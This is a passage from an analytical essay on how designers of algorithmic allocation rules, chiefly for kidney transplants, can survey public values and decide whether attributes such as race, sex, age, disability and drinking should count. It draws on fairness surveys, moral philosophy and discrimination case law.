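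However, people may choose a coin toss for different reasons. In a larger study, the researchers gave 132 people the coin option in 40 comparisons each and tested different explanations of when they used it. Some people seemed to toss a coin when they found the patients about equally deserving, and others when both patients had a strong claim. The estimated priorities were similar with and without the coin option, and people favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependants. The option also showed how often people would rather not apply these priorities.

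A survey respondent who tosses a coin between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker may think that neither age nor drinking should count, or that both matter so much that the choice is impossible. A designer can't tell which from the coin toss alone. The response is easier to interpret when the patients differ in only one attribute, and easier still if the designer asks for a reason.

### Finding out how an attribute should count

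People who agree that an attribute should count may still want to use it in incompatible ways. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues report interviews with 20 Americans about kidney allocation. The interviewers asked which facts about patients should and should not count, suggested others, then presented three pairs of patients and discussed each choice.

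Twelve people gave reasons for counting dependants, the attribute that separates Ruth from Daniel. Some of them cared only whether a patient had any, and others only whether the children were young. Several people were opposed or torn, partly because counting dependants seemed unfair to people without children. A model that adds the same amount for every child will rank a parent of three above a parent of one, but someone who cares only whether a patient has children would call that a tie. That person would still answer "yes" if a survey asked whether dependants should matter, as would someone who counts every child.

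Participants also had different reasons for counting past behaviour. Some wanted to know about a patient's drinking because it might damage the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should bear the consequences. These views lead to different decisions about a patient who gave up drinking ten years ago. Participants gave at least three reasons for counting waiting time: urgency, years of suffering on dialysis, and the fairness of serving people in turn. Half of the participants used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent.

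Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, two of them about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Almost everyone said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they show that a single yes-or-no question about dependants would miss much of the disagreement.

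### Asking directly which facts are fair to use

The simplest way to find out whether people approve of an attribute is to ask them. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information in deciding who could be released on bail. These are the answers of the 196 who came from Mechanical Turk:

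| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
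| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most people objected to half of the list, even though it did not include race or sex. The other 380 respondents, recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the items similarly but agreed with one another less.

To find out why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people about eight properties of each kind of information. Is it reliable, relevant and private? Can people change it by choice? Does it cause defendants to break their bail conditions? Could using it trap people in a vicious cycle or harm a legally protected group? Can belonging to such a group cause it? A single formula correctly predicted about 88% of the time, from each person's answers, whether that person would call the information fair. People disagreed most about cause and effect. The researchers conclude that respondents reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree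 about the facts, which better data might settle.

It is probably too hopeful to expect agreement on the facts to settle whether an attribute should count. Relevance had by far the strongest influence on whether people rated an attribute "fair". Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for the next strongest property. But saying an attribute is relevant to a decision is close to saying it should count. Two people who disagree about whether dependants are relevant to a kidney transplant may agree on every fact about the patients.

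In the survey, two properties related to discrimination had no statistically significant effect on fairness ratings: whether an attribute harms a protected group and whether it is caused by membership in one. A designer therefore cannot rely on respondents to reject an attribute for being a proxy for a protected group.

Direct answers may also differ from behaviour. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, had 747 Americans choose between pairs of people who needed a service, then rate how much each attribute had mattered to them. The ratings mostly matched the choices. Respondents said race was unimportant and largely ignored it when the profiles mentioned it, but they overstated how much they had relied on health. They also said political affiliation was unimportant, yet Democrats gave almost 10% more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans about 5% more to fellow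 Republicans. Because these biases favour opposite parties, a model of the whole sample can understate affiliation's influence.

Whether people approve of using an attribute also depends on the decision. Hannan and colleagues found that people favoured older recipients for pain relief and housing but younger ones for life-saving treatment and college tuition. Someone who says only that "age should count" therefore hasn't said whether to favour older or younger people, and a designer should be wary of borrowing an attribute list from another service.

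### Seeing whether approval survives new information

People may reject an attribute because they think using it is wrong in itself, or because they expect it to hurt a disadvantaged group. These reasons support different choices when leaving the attribute out hurts that group. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers studied this conflict in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021), using programs that predict whether a defendant would be dangerous if released before trial.

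Among Americans given no further information, 90% preferred a program that ignored race and 65% preferred one that ignored sex. Others first read a short passage in which experts argued that ignoring race could hurt black defendants. They said police often arrest black men for minor offences but let white men go, so three earlier arrests may be a weaker sign of danger in a black defendant than in a white one, and a program that ignores race will overestimate the black defendant's risk. A similar passage argued that ignoring sex overestimates the risk from women. Readers of these passages were substantially more supportive of using race and sex, and on average had no clear preference. Computer scientists and lawyers responded similarly.

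Nyarko and colleagues infer that many people want a program to ignore race because they expect this to protect black defendants. That may be right, but the passages gave only one side of the argument, credited it to experts and included the claim that the program that ignored race "discriminates on the basis of race". Some participants may have deferred to the experts. The groups were also small. One had 126 people, who received no information, and the other had 120, who read a passage. About half of each group was asked about race and the rest about sex. The experiment shows that opposition to using race can weaken quickly, but not what people would think after hearing the best case for both sides.

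These surveys are also dated. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected their answers in 2017 and Nyarko and colleagues in 2020, before most people had used a modern AI system. The surveys also come from the United States, as does much of this research. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, found that 23 were from the United States and almost all were from Western democracies. The newer interviews by Keswani and colleagues agree with the surveys on race and sex, but they are also American. A hospital elsewhere should ask its own public instead of relying on the older percentages.

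### A sequence of questions

Each way of asking has a weakness that another can expose, so a designer can use several in order. For kidney allocation, the questions might look like this:

| Step | Example | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Open listing | Which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney? Which should not? | The designers overlooked an attribute |
| Direct approval | Should having dependants ever affect who gets a kidney? If so, how? | People used an attribute only to break a tie, or agree on it but want different rules |
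| Choice with an equality option | These patients differ only in age. Should the kidney go to the first, go to the second, or depend on a coin toss? | People do not apply the principle they stated |
| Reconsideration | Here is what would probably happen if the hospital considered age, and if it ignored age. What do you think now? | An answer depended on a factual mistake or an unforeseen result |

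The open question has to come first, because every later question suggests attributes. It should also not give examples, as the kidney survey did by mentioning age. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about language models. If a test of moral reasoning highlights the morally important features of a case, the model no longer has to find them itself, which is much of what the test is supposed to assess. After the open question, the survey can prompt people with attributes that others have proposed, as Keswani and colleagues did.

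To measure direct approval, the survey should name the decision and ask which attributes the rule may use. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) includes such a question, about which attributes people find morally acceptable as a basis for automated decisions. It would be useful to offer the answer "only to break ties", which some of Keswani and colleagues' participants suggested for attributes they had doubts about. The survey should then ask people who say yes whether, for example, the number of dependants matters or only whether a person has any.

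The choices should include pairs that differ in only one attribute, some by a little and some by a lot, so that a designer can tell whether people care about one extra drink or only about heavy drinking. A random half of respondents could answer without the coin-toss option, and comparing the two halves would show how much of an attribute's weight comes from making people choose. If someone says that sex should not count but still picks the woman when a coin toss is available, the designer can point this out and ask which answer they stand by.

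In the last step, respondents should read the best arguments on both sides, with figures where possible. For age, these might include the years of life the hospital would expect to gain by considering it and the drop in a 70-year-old's chance of a transplant. A comparison group should answer the same question again without reading anything, because some people will change their minds just from thinking about it twice. Even informed approval may not justify using an attribute, which is a moral question, but it is better evidence of what people want than their first reaction. The designer should publish the before and after answers with the text people read, so that a reviewer can judge whether it informed or steered them.

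## Weighing the moral reasons for leaving an attribute out

Even an informed majority can be wrong about whether an attribute should count, so a designer also needs moral arguments. The main arguments for leaving an attribute out are that it is irrelevant, that people's preferences for using it should not count, and that using it wrongs the people it describes. They rule out different attributes. All three apply to race, but it is much less clear that any of them applies to heavy drinking.

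### Irrelevance

The simplest argument for leaving out race is this:

1. A hospital may rank one patient above another only because of a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Race makes no moral difference in itself.
3. Therefore, designers should leave race off the attribute list.

The first premise is the principle of treating like cases alike, on which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* bases its definition of discrimination. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example, it would be arbitrary to condemn killing a bald person but approve of killing someone who differed only in having hair. Most people think a patient's race is as irrelevant as baldness.

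An attribute with no moral importance of its own can be evidence of something important. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that race and sex often help predict whether someone will repay a loan or succeed in a job, and that the law restricts their use even when they do. Anyone who agrees with the law therefore needs a reason for the restriction other than that race and sex are irrelevant.

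Segev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Discrimination, Fairness, and Other Moral Concerns*, accepts the second premise but draws a different conclusion. Segev argues that because race and sex have no moral significance in themselves, including them in an AI system's input data is neither unfair nor commendable in itself. Race and sex can be connected with things that do matter morally, so there are sometimes reasons to leave them out, but other reasons may outweigh these. Whether a system may use race therefore depends on the circumstances.

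This conclusion is easier to accept for predictions than for moral priorities. A program that estimates how long a transplant will last might use sex as evidence without implying that women deserve kidneys more or less than men. But in a model of moral priorities, a weight on sex favours someone for being a woman or a man. If sex matters only because it affects how long the transplant lasts, the designer can include the transplant's expected life and leave sex out. The irrelevance argument therefore works fairly well for race and sex, as long as the model includes whatever they would have been evidence of.

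The argument is less useful for drinking, disability and age, because people disagree about the second premise, and using it only restates that disagreement. Keswani and colleagues' participants were split on whether drinking matters only because of its effect on the transplant. A disability may matter only through its effects on health, or it may be a reason to give someone more, as in Sen's example of dividing income.

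A designer cannot decide which attributes to leave out just by asking whether people can control them. That test would exclude race, sex, age and most disabilities and allow drinking, but it would also allow religion and marital status. People can change both, yet penalising them for either still seems discriminatory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry notes. The test also excludes too much, because patients do not choose their blood type or how urgently they need a kidney, and no hospital could ignore these when allocating kidneys.

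Another possible test is whether an attribute helps the decision maker achieve a legitimate goal. The same entry describes a restaurant owner who wants to make a profit and has racist customers. The owner would lose business by hiring staff of a certain race, so race is relevant to the owner's goal, but refusing to hire them is still discriminatory. A hospital that wants its priorities to reflect public values is in a similar position if the public is prejudiced.

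### Preferences that should not count

Some philosophers and economists think public decisions should ignore certain preferences, no matter how many people hold them. By this argument, the designer should leave out an attribute if people want to use it mainly because of such preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that policy should satisfy people's preferences, but in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person does not require helping that person hurt another.

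Harsanyi's rule excludes preferences because of their motives, but a pairwise comparison records only the choice. Suppose two respondents give the kidney to the lighter drinker, one out of contempt for alcoholics and the other because drinking might damage the transplant. Harsanyi would count only the second answer, but the model treats them identically. Dropping drinking from the list of attributes discards both. This loss is small for race, since few people have a benign reason for ranking patients by it, but larger for drinking, disability or age. The rule also fails to exclude some preferences that most people would reject, such as choosing a woman over a man out of politeness, which involves no malice towards men.

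In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone wants for themselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. He imagined racists who are not ill themselves but want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. If officials count that preference, the black patient's chance of treatment depends on how much other people respect black patients. Counting friendly external preferences is also unfair. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer's wishes effectively count more than once.

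Taken literally, Dworkin's rule would exclude the whole kidney survey, because respondents were deciding who else should get a kidney. One possible reply is that Dworkin objected to treating external preferences as benefits to the people who hold them. In value elicitation, respondents judge what is fair, and they don't have to benefit from giving that judgement. I find no similar defence for judgements that rest on the belief that some people deserve less concern.

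Someone who thinks disabled lives matter less, and so ranks disabled patients lower, is giving a sincere opinion about fairness, but those patients are in the same position as the black patient in Dworkin's example.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended this kind of exclusion in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). Rights usually filter outputs, by blocking certain results after a society has counted everyone's preferences. A rule that disabled patients must have at least the average chance of a kidney would work this way. Goodin argued for filtering inputs too, by removing some preferences before the count, as leaving disability off an attribute list does.

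One objection to filtering is that whoever does it imposes their own values. Goodin replied, in part, that people filter their own preferences when they have to defend a choice in public. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly argue that people already criticise one another's moral judgements for bias, so correcting for bias applies a standard that they accept. This reply works for race and sex, which most respondents want to exclude, but not for drinking, which most respondents to the kidney surveys wanted to count. A designer who removes drinking anyway is overruling them and should admit it. But leaving an attribute in also imposes values. If a majority wants disability to lower a patient's priority, a designer who refuses to filter imposes that view on disabled patients.

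### What using an attribute does to people

Using an attribute might wrong the people it describes even if the attribute is relevant and respondents' motives are good. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and a designer would need to check different things under each of the three accounts below.

On Hellman's account, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and whether it does depends on its social meaning, not on anyone's intentions. Firing a woman because of her sex is demeaning partly because employers have long treated women as inferior, whereas firing someone because of the number of syllables in their name may be foolish but isn't demeaning. To demean someone, a person or institution must also have power over them, as a hospital has over its patients. Reinhardt (2024) applies the same test to algorithms and connects it with Kant's idea that everyone is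 owed respect.

Critics doubt that social meaning matters by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a tourist who unknowingly uses a local slur. If the word harms nobody and the tourist could not have known better, it is hard to say why using it was wrong. This objection is weaker in the case of a hospital, which has time to find out what its rules will mean to patients.

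Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen ties discrimination to socially salient groups, whose membership affects how people treat one another in many parts of life. Race and sex are salient, but eye colour and star signs are not. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of its harm, especially to people who are already badly off. Much of this harm builds up through thousands of small decisions that leave a group worse off. One objection is that a single decision hardly adds to the total, but this objection is weaker for a model that ranks every patient in a country. A harder case for this view is an employer who fires a woman out of sexism and hides the reason. She soon finds a better-paid job, and nobody else is affected. If the employer still wronged her, something besides harm must explain why.

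Benjamin Eidelson thinks discrimination is wrong because the person who discriminates fails, when deliberating, to give someone else's interests their proper weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, Eidelson also thinks people can use statistics about groups and still treat others as individuals, as long as they also consider how a person's own choices set them apart. On this view, a designer who lists past drinking should probably also list whether the patient has stopped. Frederick Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen object that equality sometimes requires treating everyone the same despite individual differences.

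Applied to the five attributes, the accounts seem to have these implications:

| Attribute | Demeaning treatment | Harm to a salient group | Treating people as individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Demeaning, given the history of ranking lives by race | Adds to existing disadvantages | Reflects none of the patient's choices |
| Sex | Demeaning if it lowers women's priority; less clear for men | Worst if it lowers women's priority | Reflects none of the patient's choices |
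| Age | Demeaning if it implies that old people matter less | Can add to older people's disadvantages | Ignores differences between people of the same age |
| Disability | Demeaning if it implies that disabled lives are worth less | Adds to existing disadvantages if it lowers priority | Ignores how well a particular patient lives |
| Drinking | Can stigmatise people with alcohol dependence | Less clear, since heavy drinkers belong to many social groups | Reflects past choices but may ignore dependence and recovery |

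The accounts diverge on sex. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents saved women when they had to choose. A hospital that copied this preference would rank men lower because of their sex. Eidelson's account would count this as wrong because it fails to give men's interests equal weight. The ranking is less clearly demeaning, and someone who cares mainly about harm to disadvantaged groups might object to it less than to a preference for men. A designer who wants to rule out preferences for either sex should therefore rely on equal consideration of patients' interests.

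### Reasons to include a sensitive attribute

One reason to include an attribute is that a survey cannot reveal prejudice about an attribute it leaves out. For instance, respondents might forgive heavy drinking in a white patient but not in a black one. If the survey shows only drinking, its results average the two reactions, and the analyst cannot separate them. This is a good reason to show some respondents the patient's race, but it does not justify letting race affect who gets a kidney.

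Including an attribute may also help to correct a past wrong. For years, US laboratories used formulas that reported better kidney function for black patients than for other patients with the same test results. Patients who are not yet on dialysis build up waiting time for a transplant only once their kidney function falls low enough, so the formulas delayed some black patients. The US organ network banned the formulas in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to credit affected black patients with the time they had lost, which hospitals could not have done without considering race.

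Hellman's idea of compounding injustice helps explain why the correction mattered. People have a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice into a new decision, although other reasons can outweigh it. If the hospital had kept using the uncorrected waiting times, it would have penalised black patients again for the original error. But it could correct them without asking the public how much race should count. When an injustice has distorted a listed attribute, correcting that attribute is more precise than adding a weight for race, which would also benefit black patients whom the formulas never affected.

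An attribute may also record a real difference in need. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* suggests that differences between breast cancer in men and women may justify treating the sexes differently. Disability is a more difficult example. A designer might list it because some disabled patients find dialysis especially hard, but respondents might give disabled patients lower priority because they expect these patients to have a worse quality of life. The fitted weight would then lower the priority of the patients the designer meant to help. Listing the difficulty of dialysis directly would record the need with less risk of this, and would also cover patients who find dialysis hard for other reasons.

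### Age and the fair-innings argument

Leaving out age is harder to justify than leaving out race or sex, because there is a serious argument that age matters in itself. The philosopher John Harris discussed it in *The Value of Life* (1985) as the fair-innings argument, named after a player's turn to bat in cricket. Suppose 70 years is a reasonable length for a life. Someone who dies at 30 has missed much of what most people get, unlike someone who dies at 75. On this argument, a hospital that can save only one of them should save the younger person, who has not yet had a fair innings.

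The fair-innings argument differs from favouring younger patients on the grounds that they will live longer. If a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old would each live another five years with a new kidney, life expectancy gives neither priority, but the fair-innings argument favours the 30-year-old. A survey could include this pair. If respondents favour the younger patient, replacing age with life expectancy would discard one of their reasons.

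Harris also set out an opposing argument that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and nobody knows exactly how long that will be. A 70-year-old who wants to live therefore has as strong a claim as anyone else. On this view, ranking patients by age treats some lives as worth less than others.

A defender of fair innings can reply that an age rule need not rank anyone's life below anyone else's. Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that rules based on age can treat people equally over their whole lives, because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, whereas a rule based on race burdens the same people for life. This difference is real, but it depends on the rule staying in place throughout people's lives. Someone who is 70 when a hospital introduces the rule will have lower priority now without having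 had higher priority at 30.

The fair innings argument may also justify more than its supporters want. In 1997, the health economist Alan Williams developed a version that gives more weight to people who can expect fewer years of healthy life over their lifetime. In 2005, Aki Tsuchiya and Williams considered whether this gives men a claim to priority, since they tend to die younger than women. If group averages may count, the argument makes sex a relevant attribute again. A designer who wants to use fair innings without this result should count only the years each patient has already lived.

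The form of the age attribute also matters. In the kidney survey, being 70 had a weight of about −2.42 compared with being 30. If a designer spread this evenly over the 40 years, being 50 would have a weight of −1.21, and the model would predict that 77% of respondents favour a 30-year-old over a 50-year-old. But on the simplest fair-innings view, age gives neither of them priority, because neither has reached 70. Patients aged 75 and 85 would also tie. A designer who draws a straight line through two ages therefore commits the hospital to a view that respondents may not hold.

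People's equal worth is a good reason to reject an age weight that reflects contempt for old people, but it does not make the years someone has already lived irrelevant. Including age is defensible for a scarce, life-saving treatment if the designer gives years already lived as the reason and tests whether respondents share it. That reason does not apply to decisions about jobs or housing, where nobody stands to lose the rest of their life.

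### Whether the same reasons reach proxies

A designer may have good reasons to exclude race but want to keep district, occupation and waiting time. According to Hellman, calling one of these a proxy for race means that people should judge its use as they would judge the use of race. Whether it is a proxy therefore depends partly on why using race is wrong. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the resulting problem for programmers, who cannot remove every racial proxy without knowing what counts as one.

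Correlation alone is a poor guide to whether one attribute is a proxy for another. Nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but many women did not go there, and it is unclear how strong the correlation has to be. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz suggest that an attribute is a proxy if it predicts an outcome only because of its link with the protected attribute. They give the example of a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information but notices who belongs to an online support group for a genetic disease. Their test seems right for the support group, but it would not count postcodes as proxies for race in lending, because postcodes also carry information about income. Postcodes would count under a test that asks whether past injustice helps to explain the link, since housing discrimination is part of the reason they are linked with race. The support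 group would not count under that test, because its members would probably have found one another even in a perfectly just society.

Others think an attribute is a proxy only when someone uses it because of what it stands for. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1979 in a case about a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for government jobs. 97.7% of veterans were men, but the court found no evidence that legislators had passed the law to exclude women. This view makes sense if discrimination is wrong because of the decision maker's reasons, as Eidelson's account suggests.

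A test based on intention is difficult to apply to value elicitation. A designer might list district because travel time affects transplants, while respondents give patients from district 1 lower priority because of the race of the people who live there. The model has no reasons of its own, and the choices do not record the respondents' reasons. Intention also seems too narrow a test. An employer might fire everyone under 5 feet 10 inches in a place where every woman is shorter than that and every man is taller. Every woman would lose her job and no man would, even if the employer never thought about sex. If harm or compounding injustice is part of what makes discrimination wrong, the firings could still be wrongful discrimination despite the employer's innocent motive.

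All of these views treat race and district as separate things that happen to be linked. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake. Their first example is religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so if a statistician tried to isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of these practices and beliefs, it is unclear what would be left to measure.

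Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race and sex are similar. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual analysis treats sex as a cause of department choice and then tests for a separate effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of subjects such as mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society.

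Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Discrimination by race or sex is a special kind of wrong because of what belonging to these groups means in society.
2. That meaning consists partly of social patterns, such as where people live, what they study and how others treat them.
3. These patterns are therefore parts of race and sex as social categories, and not merely their effects.
4. So removing race or sex while leaving the patterns in place does not remove everything that made its use objectionable.

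They support the first step with the example of attached earlobes. A university that rejected applicants for having them would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but its decision would lack what makes sex discrimination so serious. If people with attached earlobes also faced pressure to avoid mathematics and had fewer opportunities throughout life, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination.

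If the argument is right, deleting the race column from a spreadsheet and keeping the rest is a well-defined operation with an unclear moral result. The same is true of neutralising, which removes the weight fitted to race but keeps the weights on the other attributes. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise the related problem that tests asking what would have happened if someone had been of another race may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

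This argument is hard to take further for two reasons. First, an individual can depart from the pattern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves describe a Catholic who has not attended Mass since childhood, and a survey can describe a black patient who lives in a mostly white district. Designers can therefore vary race and district separately, although this does not separate their social meanings. Second, the argument provides no test for which patterns help to make up race. Housing segregation plausibly does, but a small difference in blood pressure may only be correlated with race.

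The argument also complicates Segev's claim that race has no moral significance in itself. The claim is easy to accept if race means skin colour or ancestry, but much less obvious if it also includes a history of exclusion and unequal treatment. Segev could reply that race matters only because of its connection with the unequal treatment. The disagreement is then partly about what "race" covers, but both sides have to examine the unequal treatment before deciding what a system may use.

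Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that every use of such an attribute is wrong, because that conclusion would still need a moral argument. Waiting time may be connected to race, but years on dialysis are also a good reason to give someone a kidney. A hospital can defend using waiting time for that reason, especially if it corrects for late diagnoses, but leaving race off the list of attributes is not a sufficient defense.

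## Striking out attributes the law forbids

The law may forbid using an attribute that a designer has good moral reasons to include. Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and it roughly matches direct discrimination in European law. A model that gives a protected attribute its own weight does this explicitly. Bigman and Gray's forced choices implied a weight of 1.96 for being female. With that weight, an otherwise identical man and woman get different scores solely because of their sex.

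Copying a weight for a forbidden attribute from people's choices does not make that weight lawful. In the 1980s, an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to help the school handle its many applications. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes how he studied the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to reproduce them. To get a close match, he included negative weights for women and for applicants who were not white. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally, even though the program only copied what its selectors were already doing. A model fitted to survey answers copies people in much the same way, except that a computer finds the weights.

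### Public approval as a defence

US courts have rejected arguments similar to one that a hospital surveying the public might make. The hospital might argue that its case differs from that of St George's, where the selectors worked for the school, because it is carrying out the wishes of the people it serves.

*Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) began as a custody dispute between a divorced white couple in Florida. The mother had custody of their three-year-old daughter, and the father asked for custody after the mother began living with a black man, whom she soon married. The trial judge found no fault with either parent's devotion or housing, or with the new husband's respectability. He also thought the father's resentment was not a good enough reason to move the child. But he gave the father custody because he expected other people's prejudice to hurt the girl if she grew up in a racially mixed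 household.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It accepted that the prejudice was real and might harm the child, but held that the law cannot, "directly or indirectly", give effect to private biases. A public hospital could similarly fear that people would donate fewer organs unless its priorities matched theirs. After *Palmore*, that fear would not justify ranking patients by race. The ruling is less helpful for private hospitals or age weights because it applies the US Constitution, which restricts public bodies and is much stricter about race than about age.

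Private organisations have to follow discrimination statutes instead. In 1967, Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American Airlines, which hired only women for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, lets an employer hire by sex if this is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. It has no such exception for race. The trial court sided with Pan Am because passengers overwhelmingly preferred women and a psychiatrist testified that women were better at meeting passengers' psychological needs.

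In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit disagreed. An airline's primary function is to transport people safely, and nobody had suggested that male stewards prevented this. Pan Am already employed 283 of them on foreign flights. The court held that a company may consider customers' preferences only if it could not otherwise perform its primary function, because Congress had passed the law partly to overcome such prejudices.

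A hospital probably could not justify ranking men below women by arguing that the whole purpose of its system is to reflect public values. The court treated pleasing passengers as a side issue for Pan Am, and a hospital's main function is to treat patients, which it can do without that ranking.

*Diaz* was about jobs, so it is only a guide to how a court might think about kidneys. The main US statute for health care is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) explains that it prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in certain health programmes, including those that receive federal money. Its scope can change. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it would stop enforcing provisions that extended "sex" to gender identity,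 because a court had struck them down.

### Accurate averages

The public's preference may rest on a true generalisation, such as that women live longer than men on average. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees and paid men and women equal monthly pensions, so women's pensions cost more on average. The department therefore made each woman contribute 14.84% more than a man on the same salary.

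In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average but still ruled that the department could not require women to contribute more to its pension plan. Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and never got the money back. The department argued that it had based the charge on longevity, not sex, but sex was the only fact it had used to calculate the difference. The Court also noted that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race, and that no one could reasonably read the statute to allow lower pay on that basis.

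Replacing a protected attribute with an estimate doesn't always remove the attribute's influence. For example, a designer might list a transplant's expected life instead of the patient's sex. If the software that produces the estimate takes sex as an input, two otherwise identical patients can still get different scores because of their sex. Such an estimate is not necessarily unlawful. Doctors routinely use sex in medical calculations, including the kidney-function formulas that replaced the race-based ones. A reviewer should find out what goes into each estimate and whether there is a medical reason for it.

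The European Union reached a similar result for insurance. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services let member states allow different premiums for men and women where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor. Two individuals and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law based on this exception, according to FRA's *CJEU* (2011), a summary by the EU's rights agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exception would become invalid when a transitional period ended on 21 December 2012.

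Its reasoning was narrower than in *Manhart*, resting on the exception's lack of a time limit, which would have let countries depart from equal treatment indefinitely. But the ruling had a broader practical effect because it applied to insurers selling to the public. *Manhart* concerned pensions run by employers, and the Court left retirees free to spend equal sums on whatever benefits they could find on the open market. An insurer may therefore be able to charge by sex in one country but not in another, even with equally good data.

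### Oregon's survey on quality of life

The closest legal precedent for value elicitation comes from Oregon. Around 1990, the state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to almost everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, it planned to rank treatments and pay only for those above a cut-off. A commission of five doctors, four health care consumers, a nurse and a social worker drew up a list of 709 condition-treatment pairs.

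Roggin (1994), in *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, describes how the commission used public opinion in its ranking. It telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen residents and asked them to rate life with various health problems from 0 (death) to 100 (good health). One question described someone who used a walker or wheelchair, could not drive or take public transport, and had no other health problems. The three lowest-rated states were this one, alcoholism or drug addiction, and being confined to a bed or a wheelchair that someone else controlled.

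The commission combined these ratings with doctors' predictions to estimate how much each treatment would improve a patient's life. It also held 47 community meetings, attended mostly by white, college-educated people, and used the values they expressed to rank 17 broad categories of care. Within each category, it ranked treatments by estimated benefit. The commissioners then moved treatments that seemed out of place, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

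The plan needed federal approval, and HHS (1992) refused it on 3 August 1992 because it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department found considerable evidence that the ranking was based on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. It cited research showing that people without a disability underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. Oregon's commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did.

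Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. HHS pointed to the state's own analysis, which showed that replacing every survey value with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places. More than 50 would move at least 50 places, and one would move 161. A move of that size could easily take a service across the cut-off.

Roggin notes that some disagreed. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought the survey had relatively little effect on the final ranking, and the critic Alexander Capron objected to using a constant of 0.5 for every outcome. Doing so suggests that people consider all outcomes equally good, which nobody believes. Capron's objection shows that 0.5 would be a poor basis for a new ranking, but the test still shows how much the ranking depended on the survey. A designer can test a disputed weight in the same way, by holding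 it constant and counting the patients whose places change.

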